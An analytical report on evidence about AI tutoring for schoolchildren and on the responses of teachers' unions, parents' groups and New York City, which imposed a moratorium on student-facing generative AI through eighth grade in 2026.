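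*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a small trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Google ran the trial of the companies' own product with Eedi, whose mathematics platform hosted it. Pupils who had help from LearnLM solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils who had only human tutors. LearnLM drafted questions for human tutors who worked alongside it, so the trial didn't test a chatbot teaching children on its own.

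The worst result comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,379 American undergraduates and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Students with the tutor also used the course's online system much less, so the lower grades may have come more from students disengaging from the course than from copying answers. The estimated losses were larger among students whose parents hadn't been to college. If that were true of schoolchildren, it would undercut the argument that bans hurt poor pupils most, but undergraduates can skip a course in ways that a supervised fourth grader can't.

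### Better practice, worse exam

The trial that best fits Weingarten's argument about cognitive offloading involved 839 high school students practicing mathematics in Turkey. Some used the ordinary form of GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. Others used a version instructed to act as a tutor, and a comparison group had no AI.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than the comparison group, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower when everyone then took an exam without AI. That deficit is about as large as the gain in the RAND trial that the industry SIIA represents cites. Students with the tutor version scored 0.01 standard deviations lower, practically no difference.

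An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Ana and Ben can each solve half of the fraction problems in their textbook, and each practices on 20. Suppose also that every problem a child works through alone, right or wrong, adds one percentage point to the child's score on a later test, and copying an answer adds nothing.

Ana works through 20 problems alone and gets 10 right, so her practice score is 50 percent. Her expected test score rises from 50 to 70 percent.

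Ben asks a chatbot for 12 of the 20 answers, all of which are correct, and does the other 8 problems himself, getting 4 right. His practice score is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, which is 30 points higher than Ana's. But because he has worked through only 8 problems, his expected test score is 58 percent, 12 points lower than hers.

Now suppose the chatbot only gives hints. Ben gets 9 of those 12 problems right with its help, and because he still has to do the work, he learns as much from each as Ana does. His practice score is 13 out of 20, or 65 percent, and his expected test score is 70 percent, the same as Ana's. The hints raise his practice score without lowering his expected test score, which is roughly what happened with the tutor version in Turkey.

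A school that judged the ordinary chatbot by its dashboard scores would see Ben at 80 percent and Ana at 50, and would probably renew the contract. So it matters whether a company reports results from practice or from a later test that pupils take unaided. The AFT's ban on "student-facing AI" also treats a chatbot that gives answers the same as one that withholds them, though their effects are quite different.

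### Was Mamdani right?

When he announced New York's moratorium on September 2, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said "I have yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits pupils in elementary and middle school, except for research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). He was describing only what he had seen, which does not establish whether an independent study of that kind existed.

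The Tennessee trial, which had appeared a month earlier, was the nearest candidate for middle schools. But its gains were no larger than those from Khan Academy without AI, so it doesn't show that the AI helped. The British trial may have included some pupils of middle-school age, since secondary school there starts at about 11, but it was company research, which Mamdani had excluded.

His statement may not hold for much longer. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), published two months after he spoke, compares the damaging university trial with another study by the same researcher, which found tentative signs that a little AI-powered mathematics practice might help struggling middle schoolers. This is weak evidence against a policy, but it concerns the right age group.

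For elementary schools, the most direct challenge comes from Amira Learning, whose chief executive, Mark Angel, said that no similar teaching product had been tested as often, or "by as many independent teams," with such consistent benefits. Susanna Loeb, who runs a Stanford center that studies tutoring, disagreed, saying in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that researchers had no solid evidence of AI tutoring succeeding on a large scale in the United States. Amira's leaders say their platform builds on earlier research, which includes a review of intelligent tutoring systems, the older type of program that did well in Horvath's table.

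Mamdani's statement is too sweeping if "AI" includes those older programs. But his moratorium covers generative AI, and if his statement is read the same way, he was right about elementary schools, judging by the evidence cited in this dispute, and his claim about middle schools is defensible.

His reason for dismissing company research is understandable, and Weingarten wants the same rule for her research consortium. The RAND trial shows the advantage of public money, because a company's product went through a large independent test and the disappointing first-year results were published along with the better second-year ones. But the grant ran for six years, and Khan Academy had already redesigned Khanmigo before the results of its two-year trial came out. Independent research at RAND's pace would mostly evaluate products that schools had stopped using.

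The moratorium won't fill the gap by itself. New York plans to study its AI pilots, but all five are in high schools.

### Ages 5 to 11

None of the parties seems to have cited a randomized trial that measured what children aged 5 to 11 learned from generative AI. The two pieces of evidence closest to that age group are Albuquerque's improved reading scores, which had no comparison group, and the Stanford study in which elementary pupils barely used an AI reading tutor. The Stanford study suggests that many children would get little from the tutor because they wouldn't use it, but it doesn't show that the tutor failed to teach. Loeb says low take-up is the biggest finding about AI tutors so far.

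Results from teenagers apply only partly to young children. Offloading could well be worse for an eight-year-old, who knows less, is less able to spot a wrong answer and probably has less patience for a hard problem. That is a sensible reason to keep ordinary chatbots, which only answer questions, out of elementary classrooms. The Turkish trial gives it some support, even though its participants were much older.

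The same reasoning doesn't work as well for a program that listens to a child read, because the child still has to say the words and there is less for the machine to take over. But the program could misjudge why a child is struggling. Wendy Graham, a teacher in Las Cruces, New Mexico, watched her daughter stumble over the word "usually" while using Amira. The program had her repeat the word and spend time defining it. Graham said her daughter already knew what it meant and had only failed to decode it. A trial would have to measure how often the program makes this kind of mistake, and whether children who use it read better months later, on paper, than classmates who spent the same time with a book or a teacher.

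Until somebody runs that trial, a district can reasonably refuse to pay for AI tutors for this age group, but it has only a weak basis for telling parents that the tutors do harm. The choice also depends on what would replace them. According to a brief from Loeb's center, the intensive tutoring that has been proven to work is led by people and depends on a relationship that keeps pupils coming back. Human tutoring is the better-supported option for a second grader who is behind in reading, but a school that stops using AI tutors still has to find the money for a human one.

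## How parents' groups and other unions responded

In an Action Network petition written while Zohran Mamdani was mayor-elect, New Yorkers who wanted AI out of the city's classrooms proposed spending less on ed tech contracts and putting the money toward smaller classes, school repairs and childcare. They didn't estimate how much the city would save.

The petition came months before Weingarten's speech, and the other big campaigns had also started by then, so none of them was a response to the AFT. Los Angeles parents founded Schools Beyond Screens in 2025, and the nonprofit Fairplay called for a five-year pause in April 2026. If anything, the union moved toward the parents' position. Horvath, whose research Weingarten relied on in May, had signed Fairplay's call in April.

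### What the campaigns want

Fairplay, a Boston group that campaigns against marketing to children, made the broadest demand. Its *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) asked schools to stop using all student-facing generative AI from prekindergarten through 12th grade. In the United States and Canada, 120 organizations and 142 experts signed, according to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026). The signers included Schools Beyond Screens, the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, New York's AI Moratorium (AIM) Coalition, several anti-trafficking groups and an association of Waldorf kindergartens. Some teachers signed as individuals, but no teachers' union did.

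Unlike Weingarten, Fairplay's campaigners named products they meant, including Khanmigo, Amira, Gemini and ChatGPT. Their pause would also apply to high school students, whom the AFT would allow to use AI under supervision.

After the five years, a product could return only if it improved learning without cognitive offloading and showed "absolute safety" on everything from addiction to data privacy. Schools could never use it in place of a teacher. During the pause, governments would commission independent audits, keep a public record of the AI products in use and set up a way to vet new ones. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaigners wanted a permanent ban on any product that failed safety testing during the pause.

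No company can prove absolute safety, so taking that condition literally would turn the pause into a ban. The condition about learning has a different problem. Emily Cherkin, a former teacher who helped write the call, compared AI to an untested drug, which a children's hospital would never prescribe. But researchers test children's drugs by giving them to some children, with their parents' consent and close monitoring. Fairplay's campaigners made no exception for such trials, and without them it is hard to see how anyone could show that a product improves learning.

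They also overstated the existing evidence. They wrote that students who study with chatbots do worse on tests even when the chatbot is programmed not to give answers, but the Turkish trial found almost no loss with that kind of chatbot. Horvath claimed in Fairplay's press release that nearly every study of AI in schools "reports something bad," but the findings in the Stanford reviews are mixed. Cherkin's argument doesn't depend on these claims.

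The AIM Coalition, which parents, teachers and students launched in New York in the fall of 2025, petitioned the city for a two-year moratorium instead of a five-year one. The petition called on the city to sign no new contracts for products that use AI and to suspend the student-facing products it already had, including those built into a curriculum. It also covered AI products that mine pupils' data, which could include software that pupils never see. In Chicago, school board candidates were lining up in September to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium, Axios reported.

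The New York and Fairplay campaigners didn't explain why they had chosen two years or five, and the difference matters if the purpose is to find out what works. The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee alone took two years, so a two-year pause would leave hardly any time to plan a study, run it and act on the result. Leonie Haimson, who started the New York petition and co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, told Fortune that schools had taken more than ten years to ban cell phones and that "we can't afford that again."

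Schools Beyond Screens grew out of complaints about particular products. In 2023, the Los Angeles school district agreed to pay a startup $6.2 million for a student chatbot, and a year later federal prosecutors charged the startup's founder with defrauding investors. Parents then reported that an AI app had produced sexualized images when fourth graders used it to draw the children's book heroine Pippi Longstocking. The group's petition, "Get Big Tech Off Kids' Desks," asked the district to audit its recent contracts and check that the tools were "safe, legal and effective." More than 1,000 people had signed by the spring, according to The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks*, reprinted from The New York Times. The district said it already vetted its tools thoroughly and had worked with the app's maker on stronger content controls.

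The group has supported both a five-year pause and an audit. An audit is a much smaller request, and a district could carry one out without deciding whether AI belongs in schools. The group also worked with school board member Nick Melvoin on the screen limits that Los Angeles adopted in April, and its members attended the September meeting where the district announced its moratorium on generative AI. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that they had come to ask for restrictions and had to rewrite their speeches on the spot as thank-you notes.

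### Consent

The parents' groups care whether schools ask them before giving children AI products, an issue the AFT left out of its ten points. Fairplay's campaigners complained that some schools had given children generative AI products without telling their parents, and that some had refused or punished requests to opt out. In Los Angeles, Alisha Mernick, a parent who also teaches art education at a state university, helped families at her son's elementary school withdraw their children from i-Ready, a mathematics and reading app that uses gamelike rewards. Its maker, Curriculum Associates, compared the rewards to those teachers use in class.

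A right to opt out would help parents who object to AI without taking it away from children whose parents want it. But teachers would have to prepare a second version of the lesson, and the right would do little for children whose parents don't know it exists. An age limit would protect those children too, but it would overrule parents who like the product.

Some parents presumably support a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. Nicki Petrossi, a mother who co-founded the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Axios that "you won't find a parent who's not concerned about this." Another parent had complained to her that a five-year-old who still believed in the Tooth Fairy was having to talk to chatbots. Concern is probably widespread, but concerned parents don't necessarily support a ban. Fairplay's campaigners themselves cite a January 2026 announcement from the education nonprofit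 EdTrust titled "Parents Divided as AI Rapidly Reshapes Massachusetts Classrooms."

### Distrust over company money

Cherkin had attacked the AFT earlier in 2026 in firstfish, the newsletter she writes with Denise Champney, a speech-language pathologist who also worked on Fairplay's call. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, they wrote that teachers' unions were taking money from companies that wanted to replace teachers. They compared the AFT's academy to a course on nicotine addiction paid for by a tobacco company. They also criticized the National Education Association (NEA), the largest teachers' union, for accepting a $325,000 grant from Microsoft.

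They wanted the unions to cut ties with the companies, and the AFT's break with the Gates Foundation was a precedent. The AFT received almost $11 million from the foundation between 2009 and 2014. Members objected to the foundation's influence on how schools evaluated teachers, and in 2014 Weingarten announced that the union was ending the relationship.

Cherkin and Champney didn't show that the money had changed the AFT's policies. The May speech is some evidence that it hadn't, since Weingarten proposed taxing the union's funders and keeping many of their products out of elementary schools. But the two writers also pointed to a letter that is harder to explain away. CoSN sent it to a Senate committee on the January morning when Cherkin testified there about technology in schools, and both the AFT and the NEA signed it. The letter distinguished unsupervised entertainment at home from the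 "carefully curated use of technology in schools." The AFT thus endorsed much the same argument that the industry now uses against its plan, four months before Weingarten called school technology a huge experiment on children.

### New York's narrower version

New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), the AFT's state affiliate, publicly backed Weingarten within four days of her speech. NYSUT (2026) announced on May 31 that its 82-member board had passed a resolution on screens and AI that weekend. NYSUT's president, Melinda Person, called Weingarten's plan "a vision we are proud to stand behind." Person sits on the AFT's executive council, so she may well have known about the plan in advance, and the board had probably begun work on its resolution before the speech.

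Unlike the AFT, the board would bar student-facing AI only through second grade. From third through eighth grade it would bar "non-educationally based AI," and in every grade a teacher would have to lead and supervise any use of AI. A fourth grader in Buffalo could practice fractions with Khanmigo under NYSUT's rule but not under the AFT's.

| | AFT | NYSUT |
|---|---|---|
| Screens, prekindergarten to grade 2 | None without a compelling reason | No device for each child, except for documented needs such as translation |
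| AI that pupils use, prekindergarten to grade 2 | None | None |
| AI that pupils use, grade 3 to the end of elementary school | None | Educational AI only, led by a teacher |
| AI that pupils use, later grades | Supervised | Supervised, and educational only through grade 8 |
| Companion chatbots | None until at least 16 | None under 16 |

NYSUT's version is easier to defend on the evidence, because it allows programs that might help a nine-year-old while still keeping out ordinary chatbots. But it is also easier to evade, because the board didn't define "educationally based" and any company that sells a chatbot to schools will say it is educational. ChatGPT, for example, has a study mode, but students also use it to get their homework done.

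NYSUT's rule on screens is also looser than the AFT's. It objects to one device per child, so a first-grade teacher could still show a video to the whole class. NYSUT also wants all pupils to be able to take tests on paper, which the AFT didn't ask for.

### The NEA sends the question to a committee

The NEA has more than 2.8 million members, about a million more than the AFT. When its delegates met in Denver in early July 2026, they had the chance to adopt NYSUT's limits as national policy through two proposed amendments to the union's policy statements. The amendments repeated the limits almost word for word, including the ban on student-facing AI through second grade. New York delegates may have proposed them, since NYSUT belongs to both national unions.

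The delegates referred both amendments to a committee instead of adopting or rejecting them, according to the assembly's newspaper, NEA's *ratoday* (2026). This left the NEA without an age limit for AI, but it doesn't show that the delegates disliked the idea, because they did the same with a proposal to campaign against deepfakes of children, which hardly anyone would oppose.

The amendments would have changed some of the NEA's existing positions. One would have changed a passage in which the union rejects both learning that is "totally technology free" and learning that is totally online. The other would have cut part of a passage that calls for AI literacy in every subject and at every level of education. The NEA's AI policy dates from July 2024, when its president, Becky Pringle, described AI as "a permanent fixture in our communities and schools" (NEA, 2024).

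Delegates did agree to support a ban on pupils' personal phones for the whole school day, as well as laws that promote "developmentally appropriate technology use," a phrase that both the AFT and Khan Academy could accept. They also opposed data centers that harm the environment.

The delegates' biggest concern about AI was what it could do to teachers themselves. Janet Caldwell, a delegate from Washington State, warned that anyone can now make a realistic fake video of a teacher, and that "by the time the truth comes out, the damage is already done." Sparks (2026) reports in *Teachers’ Union Approves New Fund to Help Immigrant Teachers* that delegates approved a proposal by Callie Day, an Arkansas middle school teacher, for model policies to protect teachers and students from punishment over such fakes.

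### What the AFT's delegates added

On July 18, the AFT's delegates adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which commits the union to oppose student-facing AI in elementary schools. They elected Weingarten to a tenth term as president the same weekend, so she doesn't seem to have lost much support over her change of direction.

Even after seven weeks of public discussion, delegates did not extend the special-needs exception to AI, although the resolution says elsewhere that AI policy must protect accessibility.

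The final resolution protects employees more strongly than the draft in AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026). It adds a commitment to fight for workers' right to refuse "unnecessary, unsafe or untested AI systems" that an employer adopts without consulting them, and to defend anyone who suffers retaliation for refusing. A teacher who thought a new AI grading program was unreliable could cite this commitment when asking the union for help. But a convention vote doesn't bind any school district, so the teacher would need the right to refuse in a contract or a law.

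The same resolution commits the union to promote its company-funded academy as a "trusted, educator-led initiative." Cherkin and Champney had asked for the opposite.

Delegates also passed a resolution on the well-being of students and teachers that is hard to reconcile with the age limits. The committee's version, printed in AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume Two* (2026), calls for teachers to be "pedagogical gatekeepers" who separate tools that promote learning from passive screen time. Nielsen and the ed tech groups also want schools to draw that distinction. A third-grade teacher who concluded that an AI tutor promoted learning would be following the well-being resolution, but the union would still oppose the tutor under the AI resolution.

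### Bargaining in St. Paul

At least one AFT local, the St. Paul teachers' union, already had AI language in its contract before the speech. Its president, Leah Van Dassor, told Sparks she would welcome AI that made her job faster and easier, but "only as long as people are still making the deep decisions." She also wanted to know what the safeguards were and where the technology was leading.

She wanted to protect teachers' judgment, and contracts are well suited to that. A union can ask a district to promise, for example, that it won't rely on software alone to evaluate teachers, or that it will train them before introducing a new program. The AFT's convention resolution lists many such subjects, from the purchase of AI systems to surveillance at work.

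Keeping AI away from second graders is harder to achieve through bargaining. Districts generally have to bargain over pay and working conditions, but in many places they can refuse to bargain over what children are taught and with what materials. A local union could argue that chatbots affect working conditions because supervising 25 children who are using them changes a teacher's workload. Otherwise it would have to persuade the school board, as the parents' groups do.

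### What teachers think

An NPR/Ipsos poll of teachers, which Axios reported in September, suggests that many share Weingarten's worry. Fifty-seven percent said AI makes it harder to judge what students know, 55 percent said students mostly use it to avoid work, and 54 percent said it makes critical thinking harder to build. More than half said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle AI.

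These majorities are narrow, and Axios did not give the sample size or the exact questions, or separate elementary from high school teachers. The concern about AI as a shortcut to avoid work seems to be about teenagers writing essays, and a teacher who sees this use every week may have no opinion about a reading program for six-year-olds. Teenagers also reported the problem in a Pew Research Center survey that Fairplay's campaigners cite, where 60 percent said students at their school use chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. Neither result shows how many teachers would support the AFT's limit for elementary schools.

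Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York City high school, warns her students that they will never develop strong critical thinking if they leave their thinking to AI. But she told Sparks that they use it anyway, so "we need to teach kids how to use it." She said she agreed with Weingarten, and the AFT's plan would allow her to teach her students to use AI.

Other New York teachers want stricter rules than their union does. Members of the Movement of Rank and File Educators (MORE), a caucus within the UFT, signed the petition for a two-year moratorium. One of them, Kyle DeAngelis, teaches third grade in Harlem and belongs to the AIM Coalition. After the city stopped pupils through eighth grade from using AI in September, he told Mills Rodrigo that the coalition was "overall very pleased."

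The coalition still objected to the city's AI pilots and to how few limits the city had put on staff use of AI. The second objection separates the coalition from the AFT, because strict enough limits on staff could rule out even Gabriela Aguirre's bilingual flashcards.

Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the same caucus, was more worried about teenagers. She said that even adults use chatbots as free therapy, and that leaving high school students out of the city's policy was dangerous when so many already struggle with their mental health. The AFT's ban on companion chatbots would end at age 16, when many students are still in 10th grade. Meijer's argument supports extending that ban through high school more strongly than it supports stopping a 17-year-old from using a supervised AI chemistry tutor.

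## New York City's moratorium through eighth grade

New York City's moratorium, which Martina Meijer found too narrow, was the city's third change of course on AI in under four years. The school system, the country's largest, blocked ChatGPT on its devices in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later. BetaNYC's *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (2026), a civic-technology group's close reading of the new policy, calls the earlier episode "whiplash in both directions."

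New York's mayor controls the schools through a chancellor. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and his chancellor, Kamar Samuels, both started in January 2026. They could restrict classroom AI without waiting for the City Council, but they did very little in their first few months.

### The traffic light

Samuels released preliminary guidance on March 24, and New York City Public Schools (2026) invited comments on it until May 8. Officials sorted uses of AI by traffic-light color. Green covered tasks such as brainstorming a lesson plan. Yellow covered riskier tasks, such as adapting a worksheet for a child with a disability, where a trained professional had to check the result before a pupil saw it. Schools could not use AI for red tasks, which included grading, discipline, counseling and other decisions about individual pupils.

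Nearly all of this concerned adults. Officials put pupils' use of AI in the yellow category and wrote little about it. They were still deciding whether pupils could use AI for homework or use personal chatbot accounts, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*.

Parents also objected to who had shaped the guidance. The Education Department's AI task force wrote it with advice from a council that included people from Google and OpenAI. The city also credited its data privacy working group, but Chalkbeat noted in a correction to its story that the group had advised only on earlier privacy policies.

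Before they became critics, Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, and Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the City Council's technology committee, contributed friendly statements to the March press release. Eleven weeks after the release, De La Rosa signed a letter asking the city to stop.

### From April to July

On April 16, the AIM Coalition rallied in City Hall Park for its proposed two-year moratorium and delivered a petition with nearly 2,000 signatures. Touré (2026) reported in *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* that many of those present were the mayor's supporters. They included Alexa Avilés, a council member and fellow democratic socialist, and a statewide education group that had endorsed Mamdani. They could also point to a campaign questionnaire in which Mamdani had accused his predecessor, Eric Adams, of a "cavalier approach" to AI in schools and promised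 guardrails before any expansion.

Eleven days later, Samuels halted plans for Next Generation Technology High School, which would have opened in Manhattan's financial district with about 100 ninth graders and made AI central to their studies. A 22-member education panel was due to vote on it that Wednesday. Its chair, Gregory Faulkner, doubted that any member would have voted yes, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash*, reprinted from The New York Times. Faulkner himself opposed the school's selective admissions, so AI was not the only objection. Chalkbeat later reported in a headline that the city had scrapped a tech school plan in Lower Manhattan, presumably this one.

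Samuels went further on May 26, telling an audience at Bank Street College of Education, "We missed the mark," according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). He said he had expected families to be afraid of the technology but found that they were angry and distrusted both the school system and the companies. His department was now "looking very closely" at restricting AI for the youngest pupils, particularly those aged three to five. Weingarten gave her speech in Washington the next day.

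On June 9, 29 of the City Council's 51 members signed a letter asking Mamdani and Samuels to "immediately pause" generative AI in schools. Avilés had drafted it with education advocates, and the signers ranged from democratic socialists to a Queens Republican, Bamberger reported in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*. According to the text in Class Size Matters' *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026), the council members wanted the pause to last until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails" with the public and experts, but would have allowed lessons about AI's risks in the meantime. Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, described the letter as a request for a two-year pause, but in the letter's text, only the parents' petition demanded two years.

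The council members based their case partly on a Brookings Institution report, which concluded from interviews in 50 countries and more than 400 studies that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. But the Stanford reviewers found only 20 strong causal studies in the field, so most of the 400 must have been weaker. The council members' evidence on privacy was stronger. They cited a state comptroller's audit that found the school system was breaking New York's student privacy law, and they counted more than 100 breaches of student data in recent years.

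Mamdani responded that he was "considering all of the options in front of us," and blamed the previous administration for having "hit the gas on AI," Fordham (2026) reported in *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools*. The criticism was only partly fair, because Adams's officials had started the work but Samuels had released the March guidance and initially backed the AI high school.

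At a council hearing later that month, education officials struggled to say which AI products schools were using, or how many schools used them. They also put off the final guidance they had promised for June.

In early July, Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the guidance was ready, a freeze that lasted nearly two months. He exempted software that schools needed for legally mandated services or to open in September. Many schools must submit new purchase orders every year even for programs they have long used, so the freeze could reach well beyond new AI products. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* quotes a Manhattan principal who had already built a budget and planned help for struggling pupils around particular programs.

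### How much the AFT had to do with it

Weingarten's speech came in the middle of these events but probably did little to bring about the moratorium. By then the parents' petition was about seven months old, the AI high school was on hold, and Samuels had already promised tighter rules for the youngest children. The council members' letter cited Fairplay, Brookings and the comptroller, but not the AFT.

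Some indirect evidence suggests that the speech helped. When officials delayed the guidance in June, they cited about 6,500 public comments and a "shifting national conversation," according to BetaNYC. The AFT's change of position was presumably part of that conversation, along with Fairplay's call and the Los Angeles vote on screens. In May, Samuels had talked mainly about three- to five-year-olds, but by September the city's moratorium covered pupils up to about 14.

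The AFT is unlikely to have persuaded the city to include middle schools, because Weingarten's proposed ban would end with elementary school. The parents had asked for every grade to be covered. Council members at the September announcement thanked parents for the result, and Rita Joseph, who had signed the June letter, told them "you filled our inboxes." The AFT has nonetheless claimed that the city adopted its framework.

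### The rules by grade

Mamdani and Samuels announced the policy on September 2, eight days before classes began. For the 2026–27 school year, schools may not use software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade. The rule affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the system, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Officials also limited how long a pupil may spend alone with a computer or tablet, but only the limit for the youngest pupils is binding.

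| Grades | Generative AI that pupils use | Individual screen time in class |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | None | None (binding) |
| 3 to 5 | None | Up to 30 minutes a day (recommended) |
| 6 to 8 | None | Up to 45 minutes a day (recommended) |
| 9 to 12 | Approved pilots and career programs, with a teacher supervising | No limit |

The AFT left open which kinds of AI its ban would cover. New York City Public Schools' policy page limits the city's restrictions to generative AI, so a mathematics program that only picks harder or easier problems from a fixed set could stay. The moratorium covers more grades than the AFT's ban would, but possibly fewer products. The distinction has been hard to apply in practice, and several companies dispute the city's list of 38 products whose AI features it wants switched off.

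City Hall also barred companion chatbots in every grade, with no exceptions. BetaNYC pointed out that the announcement covers this ban in one sentence and gives no reason for it, although it is the only restriction that applies to every pupil in the system. The ban is stricter than the AFT's demand because it has no age cutoff, but weaker because it applies only at school.

The screen limit for the youngest students looks much like Weingarten's, but first graders can still take tests on a computer, which she wanted to end. They can also watch lessons on a smart board, because the city counts only individual use as screen time. The rules change at third grade. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that districts often choose that grade partly because state tests begin then and students increasingly take them on computers. If New York chose it for the same reason, the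 cutoff is based more on the testing schedule than on evidence about eight-year-olds.

The recommended screen limits for older pupils allow schools to continue as before. Kelly Clancy, the parent organizer, told Education Week (2026) that the guidance "does not significantly change the material conditions of children in NYC schools." This seems right about screens from third grade up, but too harsh on the AI rule, which is a prohibition rather than a recommendation.

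### Exceptions and teachers' own use

Officials exempted assistive technology that a pupil receives under an individualized education program or a 504 plan, the formal plans that set out a school's support for a pupil with a disability. Federal and state law would have required much of this anyway. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, gave the example of pupils with severe cerebral palsy who type whole papers with eye-tracking software. She also mentioned an app the department had built to translate between teachers and pupils learning English.

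This exception is clearer than anything in the AFT's plan, but it may do little for the undiagnosed children Lisa Nielsen had in mind. The city says some tools outside the formal plans will remain available to pupils with disabilities, but a struggling reader whom nobody has evaluated may not qualify.

Accounts of the other exceptions differ. BetaNYC lists centrally approved programs, such as e-books and coding software, as exempt from the whole policy, while the school system's page lists them as exceptions to the screen limits. If the school system's version is right, a fifth-grade coding class can run longer than half an hour, but pupils still can't use a chatbot to write the code.

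Teachers may still use AI for nearly everything the March guidance allowed. They may use it to plan lessons, translate materials and write to families if the tool has passed the city's privacy review. They may not use it to grade work, monitor behavior, decide who moves up a grade or counsel a student in crisis. "Our guidance to teachers hasn't changed," Samuels said at the press conference, according to the transcript from the NYC Mayor's Office. Like the AFT, the city set far stricter limits on AI use by children than by their teachers.

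### The high-school pilots

High school students can use generative AI in two ways. Those in career programs may use the tools their future trade requires, with a teacher supervising. Others may join one of five pilots, each using a product the city has approved.

| Product | What students do with it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read texts closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
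| Edia | Work through mathematics with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos that the teacher picks | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Complete assignments and check AI output for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI projects for problems in their community | One class period a week |

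These limits come from the mayor's announcement. The school system's page gives slightly different ones, and its figures for Brisk Teaching are inconsistent. It lists 20 to 40 minutes a week, but also one or two weekly sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, which total at most 30 minutes. No limit in either source exceeds the 45 minutes a week that Mamdani gave as the maximum.

Mamdani also said that none of the five programs is a chatbot. They are not general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. But a program that coaches a student through an equation and asks for an explanation of each step does much of what Khanmigo was built to do, whether or not it is called a chatbot.

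The city capped the pilots at 50,000 students and five classes per high school, and each student can be in only one. City Hall described 50,000 as about 5 percent of all public school students. Chalkbeat put it at about 17 percent of high school students, which is the more useful figure because nobody younger can take part. The five-class cap may matter more. With 25 students to a class, a school could enroll at most 125, so reaching 50,000 would take 400 schools each running all five classes. Neither cap seems to cover the career programs.

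Every high school student must also complete two 45-minute modules a year on AI literacy, covering how AI works, bias, privacy and suitable uses in school. That isn't much time for a subject that Mamdani said it would be "irresponsible" not to teach. Students in the pilots and career programs take a longer course. Mamdani and Samuels announced no equivalent for younger pupils, although Council Member Gale Brewer praised "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8" in the same press release. BetaNYC noticed the mismatch and suggested that the city could teach AI literacy to younger pupils through its computer science curriculum, which already covers how algorithms work.

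### The case that the mayor and chancellor made

Children learn when they get something wrong and try again, Samuels said, and "that struggle isn't a flaw in the system." He gave the examples of a first grader sounding out a word and an eighth grader solving for *x*. Weingarten had raised the same worry about cognitive offloading in May. Both arguments have the same weakness as evidence for a ban, because some programs give hints and leave the struggle to the pupil.

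Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor, had described at the Bank Street event in May how such programs can still go wrong. He had watched a Bronx class use an AI tutor to learn to turn fractions into decimals. Many pupils eventually got the right answers, but few seemed to understand what they were doing, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to spend much time with any of them. One classroom can't establish how often this happens, but it suggests that an AI tutor can withhold answers and still fail to teach the idea, while also taking up the teacher's attention.

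Mamdani compared AI to a stove. A six-year-old is too young to use one safely, he said, but a 16-year-old is old enough to learn. The comparison supports having an age limit but does little to show what the limit should be. He and Samuels justified the looser rules for high schools by saying that those students are about to enter a world full of AI. This is a reason to let 16-year-olds use AI, but it doesn't explain why 13-year-olds shouldn't, and there is little evidence for or against its use in middle schools.

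The mayor's other theme was profit. He promised to judge products by whether they help pupils, regardless of how much money they make or how long the city has worked with the seller. That is a sound rule for a buyer, but a company's profit motive is only a reason to distrust its research, not evidence that its product fails.

Reporters asked Mamdani why he had chosen one year when parents wanted two. He said a year would give the city time to evaluate the results, and that he would extend the policy if they warranted it.

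### Critics who wanted more

The AIM Coalition called the policy "a step in the right direction" but objected to the pilots. David Monahan of Fairplay also called it "a step in the right direction," but told Gioino that it "raises serious concerns" and urged the city to adopt the coalition's proposed two-year moratorium.

De La Rosa and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the state senate's technology committee, objected that the city was starting the pilots "with no prior evaluation criteria established." In their joint statement, quoted in BK Reader's *Mixed Reactions About NYC’s New AI Ban in Schools*, they asked Samuels to postpone the pilots until the city could assess them properly. The objection is strong because officials present the pilots as a way to find out what works. If officials choose the measure of success after seeing the results, they can find one that makes almost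 any product look successful.

Samuels had promised "real monitoring built in from day one." In late November, nearly three months after the announcement, the school system's page still said officials were developing "a limited evaluation plan."

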